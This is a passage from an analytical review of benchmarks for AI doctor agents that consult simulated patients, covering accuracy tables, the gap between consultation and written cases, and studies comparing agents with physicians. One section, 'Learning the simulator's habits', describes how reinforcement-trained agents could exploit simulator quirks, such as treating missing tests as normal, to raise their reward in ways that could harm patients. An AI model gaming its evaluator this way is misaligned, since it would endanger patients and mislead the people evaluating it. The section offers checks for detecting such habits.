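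The doctor agent can also search 18 medical textbooks or an online collection of research articles, clinical reference texts and Wikipedia pages. It decides when to search and what to search for. The researchers compared these tools with three ways of making the model reason more explicitly.

| Tool | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
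| None | 53.2% | 40.2% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 48.1% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 35.5% | 31.2% | 4.7% |
| The same, with an example | 51.4% | 41.1% | 39.6% | 36.3% | 32.7% | 14.0% |
| Reflection on its reasoning | 40.2% | 42.2% | 37.3% | 40.1% | 29.8% | 19.6% |
| Textbook search | 48.6% | 38.3% | 30.8% | 21.4% | 27.1% | 14.9% |
| Web search | 52.4% | 43.9% | 29.9% | 25.2% | 28.1% | 15.2% |
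| Notebook | 56.1% | 43.2% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 28.0% | 4.8% |

Every tool lowered GPT-3.5's score, so none helped every model. The scores appear to be based on about 107 patients, so one patient changes a score by roughly one percentage point, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Llama 3's gain with the notebook, from about 23 correct diagnoses to 44, is too large to be explained by chance.

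It is less clear that Llama 3 learned from experience. An instruction to reason step by step, without any memory, already raised its score by 14 points. That instruction also includes a reminder to use the words "Diagnosis Ready", without which AgentClinic's program doesn't register a diagnosis. Llama 3 may have failed many cases in the basic version only because it never gave its answer in the required form. To find out, a builder could count the consultations that ended without a diagnosis, or give the model a fixed notebook of sensible advice written by another model.

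Textbook search lowered the scores of four of the six models. A model that has already learned from medical texts may gain little from another passage, while a poorly chosen search can return pages about the wrong disease. If a search uses up a turn, as a test request does, the doctor agent can also ask one fewer question.

More elaborate tools have produced similar results. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* also tested Manus and OpenManus, two general-purpose systems that plan their own steps and use tools. They were only modestly more accurate than ordinary language models but used more than ten times as many tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for a model's work. For the same money, a hospital could run the ordinary model ten times and use the most common answer, or pay for a better model, so such a system needs to outperform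 both alternatives. Builders should also block searches for the test cases and their published answers.

### Learning the simulator's habits

Memory and tools leave the model itself unchanged. *DoctorAgent-RL* (2025) instead trains the doctor model by reinforcement learning. It holds many conversations with a patient agent, and an evaluator rewards it for good consultations. In symbols, training looks for the way of behaving π that has the highest average reward in the simulator:

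π* = argmax E[reward | π, simulator]

This formula does not involve real patients, so if the simulator differs from a real clinic in a way that affects the reward, training will adapt the doctor model to the simulator.

A model could learn bad habits from the way a simulated clinic handles missing tests. In AI Hospital and AgentClinic, missing tests come back normal, so a model trained there could learn to discount normal results and keep pursuing a disease after a test has ruled it out. In ClinDEF, tests for the right disease nearly always come back positive, so a model could learn that a single normal result is enough to rule a disease out. Either habit would raise the score in the clinic where the model learned it, but could harm a patient.

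Other habits are easy to predict. If tests are free and harmless, the model has no reason to limit how many it orders. If the patient agent always answers truthfully and to the point, the model never has to rephrase a question. And if the grader agent accepts "overactive thyroid" for Graves' disease, the model gains nothing by looking for the cause.

Agents with a memory can pick up such habits too. One of the sample notes in AgentClinic's notebook instructions is a lesson about a piece of software: "The measurement agent provided me important information, I should use this more often". The shorter consultations in MedEvoEval may reflect real efficiency, or the agents may have learned that its simulated patients have little more to tell after five or six turns. Habits can also spread from one model to another. Zhang has released 3,386 single decisions for training other agents, all taken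 from consultations that scored high under the simulator's own rules.

A builder can look for these habits by testing the trained doctor agent in a new simulated clinic, with a different simulator model, a different rule for missing tests and patients from another source. If half of the improvement disappears, that half was probably specific to the first simulator. This test will miss some habits because most simulated clinics have the same faults, such as free tests and patients who always cooperate. To find those habits, the builder has to have the doctor agent question real people.

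## Why models score lower in consultation than on written cases

Teams, memories and tools are all meant to close the gap between models' scores in consultations and their scores on complete records. In AI Hospital, GPT-4's diagnosis score in consultation was half its score with all the information. Part of such differences comes from missing facts, and another large part comes from the lack of answer choices, which many written tests provide. The best models of late 2026 seem to lose much less accuracy in consultation than GPT-4 did.

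### AI Hospital's "less than half"

Fan and colleagues write that even GPT-4 in consultation achieved less than half of the "upper bound", which is the result it got when given all the information. Their figures only partly support this.

| Measure | Consultation | All the information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.4 | 58.9 | 50% |
| Reasons for the diagnosis | 30.8 | 66.6 | 46% |
| Treatment | 26.9 | 53.2 | 51% |
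| Matching disease names (F1) | 30.3 | 46.9 | 65% |

The claim holds for the reasons, barely holds for diagnosis (49.9%) and fails for treatment. The first three ratios also depend on how the grades were rescaled. On the original scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4 averaged 1.88 for diagnosis in consultation and 2.77 with all the information, a ratio of 68%. A safer summary is that GPT-4 lost about 0.9 points on that scale.

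In consultation, GPT-4 named fewer diseases than when it had all the information, 1.5 per patient instead of 2.3, and so missed more of those in the patient's record. It found only 22% of the recorded diseases, compared with 39%. It was nearly as often right about the diseases it did name, as 50% of them were in the record, compared with 59%.

Only GPT-4 took the test both ways. Comparing another model's consultation score with GPT-4's 58.9 would mix the effect of the consultation with the difference between the models. The seven models' consultation scores can be compared with one another:

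| Doctor model | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.0 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 26.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 61.7 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| Wenxin-4.0 | 67.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 22.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (34B) | 68.4 | 30.3 | 25.2 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 17.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (13B) | 61.1 | 24.4 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Baichuan (13B) | 52.6 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 14.0 |

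All seven models were much better at collecting symptoms than at choosing tests. Fan and colleagues also found that diagnoses improved as the collected information became more complete. This correlation can't show how much a poor interview lowers diagnostic accuracy, because a stronger model may both ask better questions and reason better. The correlation also has exceptions, such as GPT-3.5, which had the best score for examinations but scored lower than four other models on diagnosis.

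### What the complete record gives away

The version with all the information spares GPT-4 the conversation and also shows it which tests the original doctor thought worth ordering. In consultation, GPT-4 has to think of those tests itself.

The 58.9 therefore measures diagnosis after another doctor has planned the investigation. The 29.5-point difference reflects both the loss of that doctor's judgement and the difficulty of having to ask questions. A builder can separate the two effects with a third version of the evaluation, in which the model receives the patient's whole history at the start but still has to order the tests.

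### GPT-4's 219 failures

Fan and colleagues reviewed by hand the 219 cases in which GPT-4 got the lowest grade for diagnosis, and sorted them into three types.

In 99 cases (45%), GPT-4 did not order a test it needed. For instance, it missed one patient's gallstones because it never recommended an abdominal ultrasound. GPT-4 can presumably state that ultrasound detects gallstones, so more textbook knowledge might not have helped. A written case never measures whether a model would order the ultrasound, because the case already includes the result.

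In another 52 cases (24%), GPT-4 focused on a complication and overlooked the disease causing it. For example, it might explain the swelling in a patient's foot but miss the diabetes. These failures involve both questioning and reasoning, since a doctor who wonders why the foot is swollen will ask about thirst or check the blood sugar. GPT-4 would probably get many of these cases right if it were given a complete record, because results such as the blood sugar would already be there.

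In the remaining 68 cases (31%), GPT-4 had the symptoms and test results it needed but still gave the wrong diagnosis. Asking better questions cannot fix these errors, and GPT-4 would probably have made them on written cases too. But some may have been counted as errors only because the reference diagnosis was wrong.

The counts are rough because the types overlap. A doctor agent that thinks only about the foot will also fail to order the blood sugar test, and the reviewer has to choose one type. Still, the counts and the scores both indicate that missing information was only part of the problem. When given all the information, GPT-4 regained 29.5 of the 70.6 points it had lost in consultation, or 42%.

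### AgentClinic's fall from MedQA

Schmidgall and colleagues tested seven doctor models with GPT-4 as the patient and a limit of 20 turns.

| Doctor model | Patients from exam questions | Patients from hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
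| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

AgentClinic reports that accuracy can drop to below a tenth of the model's score on the written MedQA questions. Of these seven models, only Llama 2 could have dropped that far, since even Llama 3, the next lowest, would have needed a written score of more than 190%. Llama 2's 4.5% may reflect trouble with the format more than with medicine, because it did three times better on the hospital patients, who were harder for every other model. GPT-4 fell much less. It scored 51.6% in consultation, which is 57% of the 90.2% it had reached on written licensing questions with a more elaborate prompt.

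Scores also varied with the specialty and the language. GPT-4 diagnosed 68.5% of gynaecology cases correctly but only 32.3% of emergency cases, though these figures are imprecise because each specialty had only about 30 patients. When the researchers translated the exam-based patients, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.2% in English to 11.2% in Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 48.4% over seven languages, compared with 20.9% for GPT-4. The illnesses were the same in every language, so medical knowledge alone does not determine the score. But the patient agent also switched language and may have become harder to understand.

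AgentClinic differs from MedQA in several ways. MedQA offers answer choices and includes questions about treatment, while AgentClinic offers no choices and uses only cases that ask for a diagnosis. The doctor agent also has to find the facts within a limited number of turns. Schmidgall and colleagues' test on journal puzzles gives some indication of how much the answer choices matter. Each puzzle comes with a list of possible answers, which the doctor agents did not see. When GPT-4 was wrong, its answer was on that list 60% of the time, so the list would have ruled out the other 40% of its wrong answers.

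### Separating answer choices from conversation

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*, tested separately how conversation and the lack of answer choices affect models' scores. They used 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, presents each case either as written or as a conversation with a patient agent, and either with four answer choices or with none.

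| Doctor model | Written, choices | Conversation, choices | Written, no choices | Conversation, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B (version 2) | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

Harvard Medical School announced that all four models did well on the exam-style questions, but this overstates how well Llama 2 did, since guessing would score 25%.

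GPT-4's score fell 55.6 points from the first column (written cases with answer choices) to the last (conversations without them). Removing the choices lowered the score by 33.4 points when the case stayed in writing and by 36.3 when it was a conversation, an average of about 35. Switching to conversation lowered it by 19.3 points with choices and 22.2 without, an average of about 21. By these averages, removing the choices accounts for 63% of GPT-4's fall. The same calculation gives between 59% and 73% for the other three models.

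The drop in scores from MedQA to AgentClinic is thus probably due more to the answer format than to the interview, though the exact shares will differ. Attributing the whole drop to the interview exaggerates the interview's effect.

Lucky guesses are only a small part of what the choices contribute. If a model knows the answer to some questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, the share it knows is:

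known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting GPT-4's 82.0% for blind guessing gives 76%, so guessing explains about 6 of the 33 points it loses on written cases. Choices also let a model eliminate diseases, and they show how specific the answer has to be. Medical experts found several cases where more than one diagnosis was possible without the choices. Even so, dermatologists who answered the skin cases scored about the same with choices (86%) and without (87%), so the models seem to rely on them far more than specialists do.

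### What goes missing in the conversation

Johri and colleagues also tested whether models struggle because the facts are scattered over many messages. They had a language model rewrite each finished conversation as a one-paragraph summary, using only what the patient agent had revealed, then asked for a diagnosis. With answer choices, GPT-4 scored 62.7% in conversation, 66.9% on the summaries and 82.0% on the original cases. Gathering the facts into one place therefore recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points lost in conversation. The other 15.1 points came from differences between the summaries and the original cases. Without answer choices, the summaries recovered only 0.8 of the 22.2 points lost, which could be chance.

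Most of the loss therefore comes from information the doctor agent did not obtain, but this isn't entirely due to poor questioning. The agent was instructed to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, and CRAFT-MD has no examiner agent, so a doctor agent that followed its instructions could easily miss a physical finding or blood test included in the written case. Wording may matter too, because a model that has learned from textbooks will recognise a "vesicular rash" more readily than "a sudden rash with blisters". All the written cases that the experts reviewed used technical terms, while the patient agent used them in only 7% of the conversations.

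Follow-up questions helped the stronger models. Without answer choices, GPT-4 was right in 13.3% of cases when given only the patient's opening description, and in 26.4% with follow-up questions. Llama 2's accuracy barely changed (6.5% and 6.6%).

Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations about skin diseases, 45 per model. They judged that GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71%, Llama 2 in 51%, GPT-3.5 in 31% and Mistral in 9%. Llama 2 collected a complete history more often than GPT-3.5 but was much worse at diagnosis, so a complete history does not guarantee a correct answer.

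### One model asks, another diagnoses

If questioning and diagnosing are separate skills, a builder can give them to separate models. In *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet question the same patients for one to five rounds. Those three models and two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, then each made diagnoses from every set of conversations. The patients came from AgentClinic's larger set of exam cases, and each result is the average of three runs.

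GPT-4o-mini was the best questioner but the weakest of the five models at diagnosis. After five rounds of questions, o1-preview was right in 50.0% of cases when it read GPT-4o-mini's conversations, 48.1% with GPT-4o's and 43.9% with Claude's. Claude's conversations led to relatively low accuracy whichever model read them, but the five models' results are not fully independent evidence of this because they all read the same conversations.

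Liu and colleagues compare the result to Liebig's law, the principle in agriculture that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. In symbols, with questioning skill q and diagnostic skill d:

accuracy ≈ min(q, d)

Taken literally, this means that a better diagnostician gains nothing from a poor interview. But o1-preview outperformed the other models on every questioner's conversations, including Claude's. Across a whole set of patients, questioning and reasoning both seem to matter, perhaps because poor questioning limits accuracy in some cases and poor reasoning limits it in others.

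The types of questions the models asked may explain the differences. The researchers sorted questions into four types: the main complaint, details of known symptoms, other symptoms, and medical or family history. Models that spent more of their rounds on details of known symptoms tended to be less accurate. With only five rounds, a model that keeps asking about the same pain has little chance to discover a fever. The short limit may also explain why Claude did badly here but led AgentClinic, where it had 20 turns.

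Liu and colleagues also trained a model to play the patient, using 1,000 synthetic conversations based on how real patients talk to doctors. It sometimes ignores a question or asks one of its own. It contradicted its patient record in 0.3% of replies, compared with 3.7% for AgentClinic's patient agent. But the training conversations were all in Chinese, and the researchers acknowledge that the model performs less well in English.

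### Written with the answer in mind

A written case may also be too easy because its author usually knew the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* measures this using American hospital records of 1,053 emergency patients. Four fairly small open models had to choose each patient's diagnosis from 50 disease groups, using different descriptions of the same patients.

| Description | Correct |
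|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint only | 25.2% |
| Information from arrival: complaint, vital signs, past illnesses | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge report | 45.3% |

Accuracy was 14 and 20 points higher with the two later descriptions than with the information from arrival. Deleting disease names from every description barely changed these differences, but the texts still contained words such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut). On another 1,091 patients, the differences were 11 and 18 points.

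These figures are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra facts may have been available when the patient arrived. A doctor in the emergency department would also have questioned the patient then, but the database does not preserve those notes. Hindsight can also make consultation scores too high, since case files for simulated patients come from the same kinds of text as written cases. The study found that benchmark-style descriptions raised the scores of interactive agents too.

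### Newer models

Progress on written tests does not always carry over to consultations. In CRAFT-MD, version 2 of Mistral 7B scored 19.6 points higher than version 1 on written cases with answer choices. Without choices, it scored 4.8 points higher on written cases and 1.5 points lower in conversation.

In ClinDEF, Tang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, which correctly diagnosed between 48.3% and 72.9% of the invented patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by GPT-4.1-mini (71.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (69.6%). The top seven are within about five points of one another, so their exact order means little. Because ClinDEF has no written version of its cases, its results can't be used to measure how much consultation lowers scores.

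History taking was weak in ClinDEF. The best score for exploring the main complaint was 6.3 out of 10. The best for completeness of the history was 3.8, from Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lowest accuracy of all the models. The models that diagnosed better apparently needed fewer background questions, either because they chose them well or because ClinDEF's typical patients are easy to recognise. Scores for admitting uncertainty were also low, partly because of the consultation format. Most models scored well for justifying the tests they ordered.

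*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using records of real visits to general practitioners. In the simplest version, the model receives all the evidence and only has to diagnose and treat. The researchers then add actions, such as asking questions and ordering tests, and withhold the evidence each action could obtain. In every version, the patients are the same and the model sees no answer choices.

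Diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 points between the simplest version and the full one. It fell by an average of 4.1 points when models had to question the patient and 7.0 when they had to choose tests. This fits AI Hospital's finding that models are worse at choosing tests than at collecting symptoms. The drop from questioning is probably small partly because patients mention, on average, 2.2 of their 4.9 symptoms in their opening complaint.

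In the full version, a model can also refer the patient to a specialist, which ends the consultation without a diagnosis. The table gives results for six of the 16 models, all tested on 485 patients.

| Doctor model | Correct diagnoses | Necessary referrals missed | Other patients referred needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
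| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.5% | 57.2% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% |

The accuracy figures in the first column must leave out the patients whom a model referred, because Kimi K2.6 scored 56.7% despite referring so many patients that it can have diagnosed only about a third of them. Each model's accuracy therefore covers a different group of patients. The high rates of missed referrals are a separate problem from diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best accuracy, but it treated two thirds of the patients it should have referred to a specialist.

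### Whether the gap has narrowed

Raw scores from different clinics cannot answer this. GPT-4o was right in 34% of AgentClinic's exam-based cases and 63% of ClinDEF's, and it was the same model family in both. The cases, the rules for missing tests and the graders all differed. A difference is more informative if the same model saw the same patients both ways, gave its answer in the same form and had it marked by the same standard. Several studies come close to this:

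| Source | Doctor model | All the information | Consultation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (average grade) | GPT-4 | 58.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Johri and colleagues (no choices) | GPT-4 | 48.6% | 26.4% | 22.2 |
| Sanghvi and colleagues (basic version) | GPT-4o | 66.8% | 47.1% | 19.7 |
| Fang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 63.9% | 29.4% | 34.5 |
| Fang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% at most | 90.7% | 9.3 at most |

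The last row gives an upper limit for Opus 5.5. Its score with all the information could not exceed 100%, so consultation can have lowered its score by at most 9.3 points. This small gap is unlikely to be due to easy cases, since DeepSeek-v4-pro solved fewer than two thirds of the cases when given all the information. For the best models, the gap in diagnosis seems to have narrowed considerably since GPT-4.

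The gap has not narrowed for every recent model. DeepSeek-v4-pro lost more points than GPT-4 did in either of the older tests, though it may have had trouble with the commands for recording a diagnosis. Judging models only by whether their diagnosis is correct is also lenient. When Fang and colleagues also required the model to ask every necessary question and take every necessary action, Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 28.8% of the cases.

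## Comparing doctor agents with physicians

If a model diagnoses 90% of simulated patients correctly, it may be better than a doctor, or the patients may be easy to diagnose. Researchers can test this by having physicians question the same patients. Two studies published in 2026, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, did this. The AI outscored the physicians by about 10 percentage points in one study and by 33 to 47 in the other, but the physicians worked under conditions that probably held them back.

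### What a fair comparison needs

Doctor agents and physicians should see the same patients, start with the same information and have their answers marked by the same grader, who should not know which side gave them. Software makes these conditions fairly easy to meet. Giving both sides equivalent tools is harder. A physician at work can open a textbook, search the web or ask a colleague. A language model has already learned from much of that material, so a physician who isn't allowed to look anything up is competing partly on memory. But a physician with a search engine may find the answers to cases that have been published.

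Long studies also make the comparison difficult. A doctor who works through dozens of cases gets tired, whereas a model handles its hundredth case the same way as its first. Doctors may also give up early, since no patient suffers if they do.

The physicians should also be people who normally see such patients, and there should be enough of them. A January 2026 study from the Wharton business school compared a model with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and with one emergency physician, using an existing training simulator. A simulator built for people is less likely to favour the model, and 14,000 runs give a very precise average. But that average is for students, who may have been practising rather than trying to score well, and one physician cannot represent the profession.

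Even identical rules can suit one side better than the other. The lead that a study measures has two parts:

measured lead = (A − D) + (h_D − h_A)

Here A and D are the accuracies that the AI and the doctor would reach if the format didn't hinder them, and h is the number of points by which the format lowers each one's accuracy. If typing to a program lowers doctors' accuracy by 12 points and the AI's by 2, a measured lead of 10 points for the AI is compatible with equal ability.

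### Microsoft's panel of five doctors

Microsoft's test, SDBench, first appeared in a 2025 preprint, which describes the method in detail. *Science* published the final paper, "Sequential diagnosis with language models", on October 22, 2026.

Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive journal cases from 2017 to 2025. Each consultation starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs, with cloudy patches on his scan and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The doctor, human or AI, then asks the gatekeeper questions and orders tests from it.

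Microsoft's own entrant is MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator. It makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diseases with a probability for each, and updates the list after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
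- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would answer the same question and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel does not contradict itself.

The five debate, then agree to ask questions, order tests or, if they are certain enough, give a diagnosis.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned him, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, also running on o3, considered hospital sources of poison in its first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

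SDBench's pricing program could match more than 98% of tests to a standard American billing code. The preprint's main results were:

| Doctor | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels on o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

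The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. The models tended to do better on those 56, so their lead is slightly larger than the table shows.

With o3 and no budget limit, the panel cut costs by 40% but raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement was 11 points. Because the panel added so little to o3's accuracy, the physicians would have scored below o3 even without it. The best physician, at 41%, also scored below GPT-4o.

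These physicians were experienced, with a median of 12 years in practice, but they could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because the journal's cases are online. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases each and spent just under 12 minutes on each one, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests. Twelve minutes is short for a case that takes up several pages in a journal. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be right more often, so some of them may have stopped too soon.

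### What changed by 2026

In the final paper, some physicians could use textbooks and online references. The paper also added a second set of cases, from an emergency department. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the new scores.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references, journal cases | 20% | 22% |
| Physicians with references, journal cases | Not tested | 36% |
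| MAI-DxO, highest accuracy, journal cases | 85.5% | 83% |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper version, journal cases | 80% | 81% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |

When Microsoft announced the first results, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described MAI-DxO as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. By October 2026 the claim was "more than twice", as in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The AI's score had hardly changed. The ratio fell mainly because the physicians could now look things up, which raised their score from 22% to 36%.

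Those 14 points are about a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and physicians without references, which still leaves a very large lead of 47 points. The true lead could be even larger if any of the physicians found the published case while searching. But the models may have seen some of the answers too. In 2025, most of the 56 newest cases had appeared after the tested models finished training, but this becomes less true with each new model. The best results now come from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It adds that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, which fits the panel's small effect on o3's accuracy.

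### Generalists and specialist puzzles

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether MAI-DxO was merely good at diagnosing rare diseases. The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive. Of the 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. At work they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist, so their scores measure a skill their jobs seldom require.

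Nori and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that nobody could master every field the cases cover, and ask whether an AI that combines those fields should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. Nearly every published case has a reference diagnosis because some team eventually found it, often with more time and more specialists than any participant had. A hospital team would therefore score close to 100% almost by definition, so its score would be useless as a baseline. A better comparison would be a group of specialists who had never seen the cases, each working on those in their own field.

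The journal cases also include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint. A doctor agent that always suspected a rare disease would lose no marks on these cases, but in general practice it would send many people for needless tests.

The results on the emergency cases weaken the objection somewhat. If the physicians had lost only because the puzzles were too specialised, the gap should have almost disappeared with more typical patients. But it only narrowed from 47 points to 33, measured against the physicians who had references. The physicians did better than on the puzzles, and MAI-DxO did slightly worse. The choice of cases seems to explain some of the lead, but less than half.

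The comparison would be stronger if the physicians had specialized in emergency medicine. IT之家 describes those who took on the journal cases as primary care doctors and general internists, and family doctors don't mainly diagnose emergency patients. The physicians' 47% accuracy is also surprisingly low for typical cases. A second study with patients from the same Boston hospital makes it more likely that the test made patients harder to diagnose than they were in person than that emergency physicians are wrong about half the time.

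### MIRA and four board-certified physicians

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called MIRA. In a mock-up of a hospital's electronic record system, MIRA questions a patient agent, orders tests, prescribes drugs, books operations and admits patients. The cases come from 574 emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, each with one of eight conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, an inflamed pancreas, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lungs, or pancreatic cancer.

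Two physicians first reviewed 600 cases and removed 26 whose records lacked evidence needed for the diagnosis, such as a chest image for pneumonia. After this check, which few simulated clinics include, hardly any of the failures should be due to a missing result.

The patient agent answers only from the history of the present illness, the part of a hospital report that describes how the patient's trouble began. The researchers blanked out mentions of the diagnosis in the reports. To test the agent, they rephrased questions from the consultations and found that its answers to the original and rephrased versions agreed in 99.4% of 622 pairs. They read all 933 conversations that MIRA and two groups of physicians had held with the agent, and found none in which it gave away the diagnosis too early. They also tried 880 times to trick the agent into revealing the diagnosis, and failed every time.

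With no leaks in 933 conversations, the true rate is probably below 0.4%. The audit did not count information that a patient would already have as a leak, such as the result of an earlier scan. This came up in 31 conversations, mostly with pancreatic cancer patients, many of whom had been tested before they arrived. The audit also could not detect hindsight in the way a doctor wrote up the history. That hindsight would make the cases easier for everyone, so it should affect the scores more than the comparison.

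Two groups of physicians questioned the same patient agent for 311 of the patients. One group had four board-certified physicians, who had completed their specialist training. The other had two board-certified physicians and four residents, who were still in training, to reflect that junior doctors usually staff German emergency departments.

| | Correct diagnoses | Requested a physical examination | Share of recorded blood tests requested |
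|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% | 97.1% | 51.1% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% | 87.8% | 28.3% |
| Six physicians of mixed seniority | 71.1% | 88.4% | 34.6% |

MIRA diagnosed 273 of the 311 patients correctly, and the board-certified physicians diagnosed 243. Ferber and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000287 for this paired comparison, so if MIRA and the physicians were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur about three times in 10,000. The p-value and the totals together imply that MIRA alone was correct for about 48 patients, the physicians alone for about 18, both for about 225, and neither for about 20. A physician working with MIRA who always knew which of them to believe would have diagnosed 94% of the patients correctly.

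The p-value accounts for luck in the choice of patients but not in the choice of physicians. There were only four physicians, averaging about 78 patients each, so one who scored 20 points below the others would have lowered the group's result by five points. The second group lost by even more, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, although four of its six members were residents.

MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians also varied by disease. For inflammation of the pancreas, MIRA scored 95.2% and the physicians 78.6%. For lung clots and gallbladder inflammation, their scores were nearly the same. Both did comparatively poorly on pneumonia and urinary infections.

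MIRA also came closer to the original hospital's treatment, requesting 53.5% of the recorded procedures, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. Its prescriptions followed medical guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points.

For tests, the study combines missing and superfluous orders in one number, the Tversky distance, where lower is better:

distance = 1 − c / (c + 2e + m)

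Here c is the number of tests ordered that are also in the record, e the number of extra tests and m the number missed. The average record contains about 36 blood values. If one doctor orders only 10 of them and another orders 18 plus four extra tests, their distances are 0.72 and 0.59, so the second doctor looks better even if the first doctor's 10 values were enough for the diagnosis. The average distances for blood tests were 0.61 for MIRA and 0.78 for the board-certified physicians. MIRA's testing was therefore closer to that of the hospital in Boston, which is only indirect evidence of better medicine.

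### What a physician's score shows about the physician

Physicians diagnosed about one patient in five correctly in SDBench's first version and almost four in five in MIRA's simulation. Even in two studies that used emergency patients from the same hospital, physicians' accuracy was 47% in one and 78% in the other. The physicians were different people, and MIRA's eight conditions are common and have fairly clear diagnostic tests. But the range is so wide that a physician's score must depend at least as much on the benchmark as on the physician.

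MIRA's results contain several signs that the format hurt the physicians' performance. For example, the board-certified group requested no physical examination for about one patient in eight. They probably wouldn't skip it so often with a person in pain in front of them. In the simulation, an examination is one more request to a computer, which is easy to forget.

To make the task harder for MIRA, Ferber and colleagues offered no ready-made blood test panels, so each value had to be chosen separately from a list of 246. A program can name 20 values as easily as two, but a person picking them one by one will tend to stop early. If the physicians faced the same list, as the study's "identical conditions" suggest, this rule probably hindered them more than MIRA. The physicians may also have omitted treatments because nobody was going to receive them.

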